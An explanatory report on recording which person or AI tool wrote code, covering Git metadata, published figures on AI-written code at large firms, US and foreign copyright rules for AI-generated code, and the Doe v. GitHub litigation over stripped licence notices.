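# Provenance records for AI-written code: law, methods, and use in audits and investigations

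## What it means to record the origin of code

A provenance record for software is data on which person or AI tool produced a piece of code, when, and under whose direction. Programmers have kept a simple kind of provenance record for decades by storing their work in a version-control system, usually Git, which saves each change with a name, a date and a short message. Years later, anyone puzzled by a line can look up the change that added it and find out whom to ask.

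The lookup relies on the named person having written the code. AI systems now write much of the new code at large software companies, and unless somebody adds a note, the saved change may carry only a person's name. In June 2025 Sasha Levin, a developer of the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), told a conference that a large language model had written the whole of a patch, or small change, that went into version 6.15 of the kernel under his name. The model also wrote the patch's description, and Levin reviewed and tested the result, according to *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025). The patch moved a lookup table from one programming interface to another. The old code gave the table's size as 128, and the model correctly changed this to 7 because the new interface takes an exponent (2 to the power of 7 is 128). Corbet's follow-up, *On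 the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (2025), reports that the news surprised some kernel developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch.

### How a change gets into a program

A repository holds a program's files and the full history of changes to them. A developer works on a copy of the repository and saves a batch of edits as a commit, the unit in which Git keeps history. Each commit names an author and a committer. Chacon and Straub's *Pro Git*, the standard book on Git, defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. The two differ when, for instance, a maintainer applies a patch that somebody else emailed. Git takes both names from settings on the developer's computer, and the developer can set them to anything.

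The developer then asks the project to add the commits to its main version, which on most platforms means opening a pull request. Kernel developers send patches to a mailing list instead. Colleagues review the change, comment on it and may ask for revisions, automatic tests run, and somebody with the right permissions merges it. From time to time the project turns the merged code into a release, which users install.

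A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps with limited supervision, and it can do most of this chain. De La Cruz (2026), in *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, describes agents that plan, search a repository, edit several files, run the tests and repair what fails, while people move towards specifying and supervising the work. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes human review as a new bottleneck. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same problem in records of 300 million work events from 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions.

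Git's two name fields fit this division of labour badly. Levin did not write his patch in the sense *Pro Git* gives to "author", yet he was the only person who could vouch for it. Git has no field for the person who asked for a change or for the tool that wrote it, though some projects now record them in trailers, which are structured lines at the end of the commit message. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, a paper from the software company JFrog, argue that the controls around a commit have a deeper problem, because review, approval and later audit all assume a colleague who stays around and can explain the change. There is no such colleague once an agent's session ends. The person who started the session is still there, but may not know why the agent chose one method over another.

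### Four questions about origin

Recording the origin of code means recording four things: which tool and model produced it, which lines they produced, who directed and who approved the work, and what instructions, documents, and existing code served as input.

A sample record from Kainan and Hershman's paper, which proposes a design but does not report on its use, illustrates these differences. The task is to limit how often customers' programs may send orders to a web service. The prompt tells the agent to check the company's guidelines and then add a token bucket, a method in which each request uses up a token and tokens are replenished at a fixed rate. The work produces one commit after three agent sessions and just under twenty minutes. The record lists the editing tool, Cursor, with its version number, and the model, both as the user requested it and as the exact dated version that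 ran. It also cites the guidelines and names an owner for the work and a reviewer, who in this sample are both Ada.

Suppose the limiter lets too many orders through. The model's name would help the company find other commits from the same model, but it would not show that the model wrote the faulty line, because Ada may have changed the number by hand before saving the commit. A record of which lines came from the agent would show whether the agent wrote that line, but not why the number was wrong. The agent may have copied it from an incorrect guideline, which the session log, the stored record of prompts, replies and actions, would reveal. The log would not show whether Ada or a second person had compared the finished code with what the business needed. The reviewer's name alone would not answer any of the technical questions.

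People want provenance records for different reasons, and the detail they need varies. A security team looking for code written by one bad model version can do without line numbers. A company that wants to enforce copyright in its code may need them, because US copyright protects only what a human created. Programmers may also want detailed records while they work. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) reports interviews with eight developers, all in their twenties, who had trouble telling the AI's code from their own when both were unsaved in the same files. One wanted a tool to show which sections the AI had written and which prompts had produced them, which commits were too coarse to show. Another had tried to commit after every change by the AI, but found it annoying and kept forgetting.

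Kernel developers have also debated what counts as AI involvement. Levin asked whether using a code-completion tool, which suggests the rest of a line as a programmer types, would require disclosure, meaning a statement to others that AI had produced part of the code. Steven Rostedt, another kernel developer, proposed requiring disclosure once AI "creates any algorithm for you". That rule is easy to remember but probably hard to apply to a routine that a person sketched and a model filled in. As of August 2025, the kernel developers had not agreed on a threshold.

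### How much code AI writes

Published company figures show how much these definitions matter. In *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), an April announcement from Google, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that AI generates 75% of all the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The figure had been 50% the previous fall. Pichai did not explain how Google measures this share.

Anthropic attributed more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before it launched its coding agent in February 2025. That figure covers lines merged to production, while the 90% or more that Anthropic's leaders have cited also includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers the lower figure conservative because its system for attributing lines to Claude has gaps, and because the remaining lines include automatically generated ones that no person wrote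 by hand. The figure therefore depends on an incomplete provenance record.

OpenAI's figure is less precise. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code. As The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) points out, that could mean 80% of the lines in the codebase or some AI involvement in 80% of the coding work. Brockman's comment that it is "hard to know what percent is not" AI-written fits the second reading better. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a range of 20% to 30% in early 2025, which *AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) repeats beside the Google and OpenAI numbers. Nadella's figure is older and covers the code in Microsoft's repositories, most of which presumably predates the AI tools, while Pichai's covers only new code.

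AI's measured share of code can vary widely with the unit used. Suppose that in one week a programmer merges 1,000 new lines in ten commits. An agent wrote 800 of those lines, including some in every commit, and also wrote 4,000 lines of scripts that were run once and deleted. AI's share is then 80% of the merged lines, 96% of all the lines written, 100% of the commits, and under 1% of the code in a repository that already held 100,000 lines.

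A figure for the share of code written by AI is ambiguous unless it specifies which code and which teams it covers. Figures for Anthropic from autumn 2025, now out of date, show the problem. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI was writing 90% of code within the company, then added that this was true of many teams but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the average for merged lines at about 50%, with a minority of teams around 90%. Counting every useful throwaway script would have brought the company-wide figure closer to 90%.

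Other published figures measure different things. Some engineers have said that AI writes all of their code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, had written none himself for more than two months. Employees in an internal Anthropic survey said they used Claude in 60% of their work, which is a share of tasks, not of code. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites two outside surveys alongside Google's figure. In one, by the code-analysis company Sonar, 979 people estimated on average that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. In the other, for the monitoring company New Relic, 67% of 200 US technology managers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly output at between 51% and 75%. Sonar's respondents were guessing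 about their own work and New Relic's about other people's, and both surveys drew on people or firms already using AI, so averaging their results with Google's figure would not produce a meaningful number.

Lines are a poor unit anyway, because longer code counts for more even when it does the same job. A programmer commenting on Corbet's first article described rewriting eight pages of AI-written spreadsheet code in two. Anthropic says its engineers merge eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Still, the companies' figures support the conclusion that most commits at several of the largest software producers are no longer typed entirely by a person.

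### The case for recording origin

If every commit came with complete and accurate answers to all four questions, an auditor could find the AI-written changes to a payment system that nobody but the requester had approved, and review those first. A company that learned of a mistake that one model version often made could list every commit from that version, across all its products, and recheck them. When a fault reached users, investigators could trace the faulty line back to the session that produced it and find out whether the error began with the request, a document the agent had read, the model, or the review. The record would also identify who had directed the work and who had approved it, which would give a court or an employer a starting point for deciding who was responsible for the damage.

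Software already has a similar record for ready-made components, called a bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of what a program contains. When a package proves vulnerable, a company can use these lists to look up which of its products include it. Kainan and Hershman complain that nobody can run the same search for an agent session or a model. The need may be greater for AI-written code, because a few models write code for a very large number of organisations, and a model's recurring mistake can appear in many unrelated programs. There is also too much code to read. Anthropic's report puts commits on GitHub, the largest code-hosting platform, at about a billion in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

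The kernel developers made much the same case without any theory of governance. Kees Cook first wanted to keep tool names out of the tags on patches, then granted that they would help someone track down everything a particular tool had produced. Rostedt thought they could expose patterns of bugs, and Laurent Pinchart thought they would help trace copyright problems. Jakub Kicinski argued that information about tools mattered only during review, and that putting it in the permanent history was "just free advertising". Some readers of Corbet's first article argued similarly that nobody discloses which editor they used, and that what matters is whether the patch is correct. Kicinski's argument would hold if review caught everything, but the search Cook had in mind is for faults that review missed, and by then the patch is in the history and the discussion around it is hard to find.

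Provenance records work in practice only if somebody makes them, they are true, and somebody uses them.

Mark Brown, a kernel developer, worried that contributors would use AI tools without disclosing it, whatever the rules said. That would reduce coverage, the share of AI-written changes that carry a record. If a company searches for commits written by a faulty model and half of them carry no label, the search misses that half and their code stays in place. The company can't tell from the search which commits it missed.

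Checking whether a provenance record is true is harder than checking whether it exists. Anyone can type a false name into a commit. A digital signature makes later tampering detectable, but as Kainan and Hershman concede, a valid signature shows only that a particular signer produced a particular statement. The statement may still be false or leave out the relevant session.

One developer interviewed by Exarhakos and colleagues did not care whether code came from an AI so long as it worked and looked good, and reviewers with a growing queue have little time to read session logs on top of the code. Kainan and Hershman would leave much of the work of checking records to software that blocks any change whose record is missing or fails verification. That software can confirm that the reviewer field contains a name, but not that the person read the code.

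## Copyright in AI-written code and the duty to disclose it

Copyright gives a software company a reason to keep records of what its people wrote, and US law adds a duty to tell a government office what a machine wrote. Copyright is the right to stop others from copying or distributing a work. The author owns it from the moment of writing, with no paperwork, and the law treats a program as a literary work. Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does. A rival who copies a booking system's source code has probably taken something protected, but one who studies the system and writes another with the same functions has not.

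The human authorship requirement limits US copyright to human work, so code that an agent wrote may have no copyright owner, and a competitor who obtained it could then use it without infringing copyright. How often this happens depends on how much a person must contribute for code to be protected, and courts have so far answered only the easiest version of that question.

### What *Thaler* decided

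Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture made by his AI system, the Creativity Machine, naming the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The Copyright Act does not define "author", so Judge Millett, writing for the court, looked at how the rest of the Act uses the word. Copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, heirs inherit some of the author's rights, and a transfer needs a signature. She conceded that no single one of these provisions settles the matter. For example, married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books that the law did not let them own. But she argued that the provisions taken together make sense only if authors are people.

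The court did not decide whether the Constitution also requires a human author, or whether Thaler himself was the author because he had made and used the machine. He had told the Copyright Office that the picture had no traditional human author, and he raised his own role only once the case was in court, which was too late. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court turned down his appeal on 2 March 2026 without comment. The denial leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it.

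A company normally owns its employees' code because the law treats the employer as the author of work made for hire. Thaler claimed copyright in his machine's picture on the same basis. The trial court rejected the argument because the work-made-for-hire rule presupposes a copyright, and the picture had never had one. A company that wants copyright in agent-written code therefore has to identify a person, usually an employee, who contributed something to it.

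Companies do not usually name a coding agent as sole author, so *Thaler* by itself has little effect on them. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a commentary named after the case, predicts that the rule's practical effect "will be thin", since an applicant can simply name the person who used the AI. That is a fair reading of the opinion, in which Millett wrote that the rule does not impede protection for works made with AI. But the Copyright Office also asks what the named person contributed, and, as IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) points out, the court expressly declined to say how much is enough.

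### Which parts of a mixed program have an author

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that using AI to assist a person does not affect copyright protection, that purely AI-generated material is not protected, and that everything in between depends on the facts. The report does not bind the courts, but it guides the officials who decide on registration applications.

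Suppose an engineer builds a billing program with a coding agent. She writes the tax rules by hand. She requests a customer web page with a two-sentence prompt and accepts the result. She has the agent rewrite one of her own old Python modules in Rust. The agent writes the invoice generator, and she rewrites a third of it. She decides how the parts fit together, and at the end the agent tidies the indentation throughout the program.

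The copyright in the tax rules is hers, and the agent's work elsewhere does not change that. Having the agent tidy the indentation does not weaken her claim either. Her claim to the web page is the weakest. The Copyright Office takes the view that, with the technology generally available at the time, prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result to be its author, because they convey ideas and the system chooses the expression.

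A longer prompt would not necessarily make the web page copyrightable. In a pending lawsuit, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), in which a woman had described her company's needs to programmers but taken no part in the coding. The Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author of the program. The brief also cites *Andrien* (1991), in which a man assembled a set of maps and directed a printing firm in detail as it combined them. He could be the author because the printer only had to transcribe. Instructions to a coding agent can fall anywhere between these two cases. An engineer who asks for a page where customers can see their invoices leaves nearly all the work to the agent. If she instead writes out an algorithm step by step, the agent does little more than transcribe, and the steps are her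 own text in any case.

Programmers can argue that they have tighter control over generated code than artists have over generated pictures, because they can write automatic tests and reject any code that fails them. This argument probably does not help much. The tests determine only what the code does, and copyright covers the code's structure and wording, not its function.

The Office may change its conclusion about prompts. Its head told a Senate subcommittee in May that the conclusion reflected the state of the technology at the time (Perlmutter, 2026, *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*). Coding agents have improved a great deal since January 2025.

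The engineer has a better claim to the Rust module than to the web page, because the engineer's own work went into the module. The U.S. Copyright Office holds that people keep copyright in work of theirs that remains perceptible in an AI system's output. Its officials gave a close parallel in a webinar, transcribed in *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023). If an author writes a book in Spanish and has an AI system translate it into English, the author can register the Spanish text, and anyone who copies the English version infringes the copyright in the Spanish. By that logic, the engineer could register the Python module and enforce its copyright against people who copy the Rust. The parallel is imperfect, since a translated novel keeps its plot and characters while a rewritten module may keep little except what it does.

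A lawsuit filed on 8 May 2026, *Suryast v. Perlmutter*, may test the point for pictures. Ankit Sahni put his own photograph of a sunset into AI software and asked for a version in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused registration because the software had generated the expressive elements. IP & Media Law Updates finds it unclear what the Office could have asked Sahni to exclude, since both the photograph and the choice of style were his.

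In the invoice generator, the engineer owns the copyright in the lines she rewrote, provided they show some creativity, but not in the lines she left alone. Her arrangement of the whole program may also be protected. In *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with human-written text and AI-generated images, the Copyright Office protected the text and the arrangement but none of the individual images. For software, protection of the arrangement is likely to be thin. Many US courts follow a 1992 case, *Computer Associates v. Altai*, and before comparing two programs they set aside anything dictated by efficiency or outside requirements and anything in the public domain, which removes much of a program's structure. A court that treated the agent's lines as public domain would have to remove them too, and could do so reliably only if somebody had recorded which lines they were.

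### The undecided case on prompts

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, the lawsuit in which the Office filed its brief, will probably bring the first ruling on how much direction of an AI is enough for copyright. Jason Allen used Midjourney, an AI image generator, to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He entered prompts at least 624 times, chose one result, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. His application named him as sole author and did not mention AI. The Office learned of the AI use from press coverage and asked for his prompts. He declined and sent a general description instead.

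The Office offered to register Allen's own changes if he excluded the Midjourney image, and refused registration when he would not. He argues that photographers get copyright even when chance shapes the picture, and that AI users face a stricter standard. The government replies that he supplied ideas and Midjourney supplied the expression. The two sides finished their written arguments early in 2026. The judge had not ruled by 7 July, when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no ruling seems to have followed by early December.

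The outcome of Allen's case may not fully apply to code. The Copyright Office's finding rests partly on evidence that Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions, whereas coding agents are built to follow instructions. A win for Allen could also be narrow, because he is challenging the Office's decision-making and the judge might only order a closer look at the facts.

A court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the evidence the agency had, so Allen cannot now rely on the wording of prompts he withheld. Similarly, Thaler could not take back his statement that a machine had worked alone.

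### What an applicant has to disclose

The U.S. Copyright Office issued its *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) in response to applications that named an AI system as author or co-author, and others that left the system off the form but mentioned it in the title or acknowledgments. The Office had also registered *Zarya of the Dawn* as wholly human work. After the applicant announced on social media that the AI artwork was registered, the Office cancelled that registration and issued a narrower one.

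Applicants for copyright registration have long had to exclude material they cannot claim, such as earlier published versions or somebody else's work, and the Copyright Office now treats AI-generated material the same way. They must exclude it if the work contains an "appreciable" amount, meaning more than *de minimis* (trivial). The test is whether the AI-generated material would qualify for copyright on its own if a person had made it. A generated module of several hundred lines would easily meet this low bar, but a renamed variable would not. Thousands of accepted one-line suggestions are a harder case because each is trivial but the total is not, and the Office's test does not settle whether to judge them singly or together.

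The applicant then writes the disclaimer, which excludes AI-generated material from the claim. In the webinar, the officials used the example of a fictional program, Clothing Maker 3.0, which contained code from two earlier versions. The applicant ticks "computer program" under the material excluded, ticks it again under the new material, and may add a few words such as "previous versions". The applicant does not have to say where in the program the old code is. The officials said that AI-generated material needs the same level of detail, and that the Office would never demand a spreadsheet of every use of AI.

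A registration for the billing program could therefore exclude "AI-generated source code" and claim the rest without identifying which parts are AI-generated. The Office could not easily find out either, since it normally asks for only the first and last 25 pages of a long program's source code and lets applicants black out trade secrets. An applicant can also avoid the question by registering the human-written version before adding any AI-generated material. That is practical for the engineer's Python module, but less so for a program that an agent worked on from the start.

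### Why companies register, and what a false form costs

A company owns its copyright without registering, but it normally cannot sue over a US work until the Copyright Office has registered the claim or refused it. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that filing an application is not enough. Early registration also creates a legal presumption that the copyright is valid and the facts stated in the certificate are correct. A company that registers before the copying starts, or within three months of publication, can also claim legal fees and statutory damages, which are sums set by law that it can win without proving its actual loss.

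Omitting the disclaimer puts these advantages at risk. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Makes AI Authorship Policy Official* (2023) explains that applicants who did not disclose AI material should contact the Office while the application is pending, or file a supplementary registration afterwards, and that the Office may cancel an uncorrected registration. The law firm Finnegan adds that third parties may challenge the registration's validity. In practice, the challenger is the defendant in an infringement suit, who has an incentive to look for mistakes in the application.

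Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, inaccurate information invalidates a registration only if the applicant knew it was inaccurate and the Copyright Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. The Supreme Court interpreted the knowledge requirement in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric designer, had won a copyright verdict against the clothing chain H&M, which then challenged the registration. Unicolors had registered 31 designs in one application, which the rules allowed only for works published together, but it had at first reserved some of the designs for particular customers. The Ninth Circuit held that ignorance of the law did not excuse the inaccuracy. The Supreme Court disagreed, six to three, holding that an applicant who misunderstands either the facts or the law lacks the knowledge the statute requires.

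The Office's brief cites *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), in which a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that somebody else had created. A company that claims an agent's code as its own could lose its registration in the same way.

This standard can put a company that keeps provenance records in a worse position than one that doesn't. Suppose two companies each register a half-generated program with no disclaimer. One has a trailer naming the agent on every commit, while the other recorded nothing and the lawyer who filled in the form never asked. The first company's records are evidence of knowledge, while the second can at least argue that it made an honest mistake. That argument is not strong, because the Supreme Court also said that judges may infer knowledge from circumstances and from wilful blindness. The guidance has been public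 since 2023, and a company whose chief executive publicly says that AI writes most of its new code would have difficulty claiming ignorance.

The number of disclaimers has grown quickly. In June 2023 the Office had received fewer than 100 claims for works known to contain generated material, and by January 2025 it had registered hundreds. *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reported more than 6,000 on 21 April 2026, and Perlmutter told the Senate three weeks later that the total had passed 7,000. The Office receives about half a million applications a year, so 7,000 is roughly 0.5% of three years' applications. That seems too low to reflect how widely people use AI, although some of them will have used it only in ways that need no disclaimer. The total covers works of every kind, from comic books to software, so it does not show how many programs exclude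 generated source code.

Perlmutter also promised more guidance on disclaimers later in 2026. The Office does not appear to have published it by early December.

### Other countries

The duty to disclose AI-written code exists mainly in the United States because it depends on registration. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, bars its members from making foreign authors' protection depend on formalities such as registration, and neither the European Union nor the United Kingdom has a copyright register like the American one. Even in the United States, the rule that a company must register before suing applies only to US works. A firm that first publishes its program in Germany can generally sue in an American court without registering it, though it would still have to prove authorship if the defendant disputed it.

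The EU's Software Directive protects a program if it is "the author's own intellectual creation" and allows no other test. In cases about photographs and other works, the EU's highest court has interpreted that phrase as requiring free and creative choices by the author. The result for the billing program would probably be much the same as in the United States, with the tax rules protected and the web page in doubt.

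British law has a rule for works that a computer generates with no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author is the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating the work. Protection lasts 50 years from the year of creation. Ireland's act of 2000 has a similar rule, with a term of 70 years from lawful publication. The British rule appears to cover the engineer's web page, but who made the arrangements is less clear, since both she and the company that built the agent have a claim. In the arcade game case *Nova Productions v Mazooma* (2006), an English judge chose the person who had devised the game over the player whose moves produced each frame on the screen. A user who directs an agent for a month does far more than such a player. The British rule may not last, as a UK government consultation opened in December 2024 proposed removing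 it unless there was good evidence of its benefits.

The Beijing Internet Court went further than the US Copyright Office in *Li v. Liu* (2023). Li had made a picture of a young woman with Stable Diffusion, another image generator, and Liu used it online without permission. The court held that Li's choice of prompts and settings, and his adjustments to the results, showed enough personal judgement to make him the author, and it awarded him 500 yuan, about $70. The judges also thought that people who publish such pictures should label them as AI-generated, and accepted Li's "AI illustration" tag as sufficient. The ruling does not bind other courts in China, but a developer who wanted to rely on it would need evidence, as Li had, of the prompts and settings that led to the result.

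### Whether the pressure produces records

American lawyers now give much the same advice. Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied But One Thing Is Cert-ain* tells practitioners to have clients document their creative contributions, and Romano Law recommends keeping prompts, selections, later edits and independent work. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that businesses that rely on vibe coding, in which people describe the software they want and let AI write it, are documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in high-value projects and making more use of trade secrets.

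These records document human work, and a company has good reason not to record what the agent wrote. Suppose the billing firm sues a rival that copied 5,000 lines. If the firm's files show that the agent wrote 4,500 of them, it can claim only the other 500 and perhaps the arrangement of the code. Without such files, the rival has to challenge the certificate's presumption by other means, such as questioning the engineers, who may not remember. The firm's claim would be strongest if it kept its engineers' sketches and edits but no record of the agent's output. Those files would be of little use to a security team trying to find every commit from a faulty model.

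Two pressures limit this incentive. Many coding agents store session logs by default, and a company that deletes relevant logs once it expects a lawsuit risks penalties for destroying evidence. A prospective buyer or investor may also ask which code the company owns, and a company without records cannot answer convincingly. Both pressures are weaker than a legal duty to keep records, which US copyright law does not impose.

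A company can also avoid these copyright questions by relying on trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Trade secret law does not require a human author, registration or a disclaimer of AI-written parts. It works well for code that runs on a company's own servers, but it does not protect published code. Its protection is weak for programs that customers install, because the law allows them to take a product apart and work out how it functions. Protecting a trade secret produces records of who had access to the code, but not of who or what wrote it. It also gives the company a reason to keep session logs away from outsiders, since the logs may contain the code.

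The opposite worry is copyfraud, a term the legal scholar Jason Mazzone popularised for false claims of copyright in public-domain material. A company that puts a copyright notice on a wholly generated program may deter people who could lawfully copy it, and the law does little to stop this. US law makes it an offence to knowingly make a false statement in a registration application or to place a copyright notice with fraudulent intent, each punishable by a fine of up to $2,500. These offences are criminal, so a developer misled by the notice cannot sue under them.

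How common copyfraud is depends on how much AI-written code has no copyright. Guadamuz thinks the "no copyright" view is overstated, and for most commercial software he is probably right. Under the Copyright Office's tests, copyright protects an engineer's edits, her earlier code and sometimes her arrangement of the code, and nearly all products contain at least one of these. Like a book that quotes Shakespeare, such a program can carry a copyright notice without fraud.

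But the copyright notice does not identify which lines are unprotected. Someone who wants to reuse only the billing program's web page may be free to do so but has no way to find out, since the disclaimer in the copyright registration need not identify the generated code's location. They also cannot assume the page is free to use just because an agent wrote it. The agent may have reproduced a third party's code, the kind of copying alleged in *Doe v. GitHub*.

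## Open-source licences and credit for the code that models learned from

The programmers who brought *Doe v. GitHub* had published code that anyone could reuse as long as copies kept the author's name and copyright notice. They sued because AI tools trained on that code could print parts of it without either. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected their main claim, which leaves American programmers with no settled right to credit when a model reproduces their work.

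### How licences depend on copyright

By default, only a program's copyright owner may copy, change or distribute it. An open-source licence gives everyone else permission to do so on certain conditions. Anyone who ignores the conditions has no permission and so infringes the copyright.

The MIT licence, one of the simplest, lets people do almost anything with the code, even build it into a closed commercial product, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Copyleft licences also keep the code open. Anyone who distributes a program based on code under the GNU General Public License (GPL) must license the whole program under the GPL and make its source code available. The Lesser GPL (LGPL) is a milder version for libraries, which are packages of code that other programs call. Changed versions of the library must stay under the LGPL, but a program that only calls it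 need not.

A company that publishes its changes to a GPL program does so because withholding them would infringe copyright. If the code has no copyright, nobody can infringe it, so the licence conditions lose their force.

### The law against removing an author's name

Copyright management information (CMI) consists of details attached to a work, such as its title, author, owner and terms of use. In code, it is usually a few lines at the top of a file and a separate licence file. Section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) prohibits intentionally removing or altering CMI, and distributing works while knowing that somebody has removed it. Either act is a violation only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it will help or hide copyright infringement.

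*Beyond Infringement*, a note in the *Stanford Law Review* (Bersh 2026), traces section 1202 to the early internet, when people passed on copies of copies. Once a copy had lost its label, later readers could not tell which uses the author had allowed. Bersh explains that plaintiffs like the section because they need not prove that the copied part qualifies for copyright, and because courts have generally not accepted fair use, the defence that allows some copying without permission. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 per violation without proof of loss, so 100,000 unlabelled outputs would cost at least $250 million.

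### *Doe v. GitHub*

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, developed Copilot with OpenAI. Copilot suggests code from a programmer's prompts, using a modified version of OpenAI's Codex. Two anonymous developers sued in November 2022, according to Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan's *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* (2024). Others joined them later. According to the complaint, Copilot's training data contained billions of lines of code, including every available public repository on GitHub. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of the claims in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*.

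The programmers sued under section 1202(b) and for breach of contract, not for copyright infringement. They may have wanted to avoid the fair use defence, and an infringement suit would also have required them to register their copyrights, which open-source authors rarely do.

The section 1202 claim raised a dispute over "identicality", meaning whether the unlabelled copy must be identical to the original or only similar. If it must be identical, the claim fails when Copilot prints somebody's GPL-licensed function with the variables renamed and the header missing. Tigar required identical copies. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024) reports that he dismissed the claim a second time because the programmers had not plausibly alleged identical copies, and let the contract claims continue. Other judges, some in Tigar's own district,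 had accepted similar copies, and the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear the question before trial.

On appeal, the programmers argued that the DMCA contains no identicality requirement, and that even if it did, the exact copies used for training would satisfy it, according to Mealey's *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case* (2025). The statute's purpose gives them some support, because in 1998 Congress was concerned that people might not know which licence applied to a work. A developer who accepts an unlabelled GPL function from Copilot cannot comply with the GPL, because nothing shows that it applies.

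Bersh concedes to the programmers that section 1202, read literally, is "plainly incompatible" with training, because training necessarily separates works from their labels. Bersh still wants courts to find a violation only when the output is identical to the original work, since in those cases the removal is clear and the company could have avoided it. A looser rule could impose billions of dollars in damages for uses that copyright law might otherwise permit.

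The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), a trade group for technology companies, argued in a joint brief with another industry group that Congress wrote the provision to stop people from making exact copies with the label removed, not to stop them from creating new works. The brief distinguished removing a label from a copy from failing to put one on something new. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, took the same side. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) describes the suit as an attempt to turn a narrow provision into a new source of copyright liability. Authors Alliance (2025), a group of writers who favour wide access to their work, suggested a middle position, in which the provision would cover exact copies and large excerpts.

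The industry's reading fits the word "remove" better, because a model that generates a function piece by piece has no labelled file from which to delete the header. If anyone removed the label, it was probably the people who prepared the training data.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, the court held that the programmers had standing, meaning a sufficient stake to sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code (Miller, 16 September 2026). But it found that they had not alleged a violation, because on their own account Copilot creates new works that never contained copyright management information (CMI), rather than removing it from copies of existing works.

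The plaintiffs lost even though their complaint included examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim", so the ruling does not depend on whether the output was identical. Under the passage quoted in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), plaintiffs must allege that the defendants removed or altered CMI "from copies of existing protected works". Pointing to a similar work without CMI is not enough. CCIA acknowledges that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal, and that the ruling does not give AI-written code blanket immunity.

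The distinction could matter for coding agents. Unlike the Copilot described in the complaint, an agent may open a GPL file during a session and copy a function from it without the header. That looks much more like removal from an existing copy than like a model generating similar text from its training, and the session log would be the natural evidence of it.

The programmers' other theory was that the companies removed CMI from the code before or during training. The court refused to consider it because the programmers had forfeited it. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that they had not given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it. The ruling therefore does not decide whether stripping licence headers from training data is lawful.

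Plaintiffs elsewhere are pressing that theory. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media Inc v OpenAI Inc* (2024), news publishers alleged that OpenAI had stripped copyright management information (CMI) from thousands of their articles before training ChatGPT on them. The federal appeals court in New York scheduled argument for March 2026 on whether the publishers have standing. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a judge in California dismissed an artist's claim over CMI in training images but let the artist try again.

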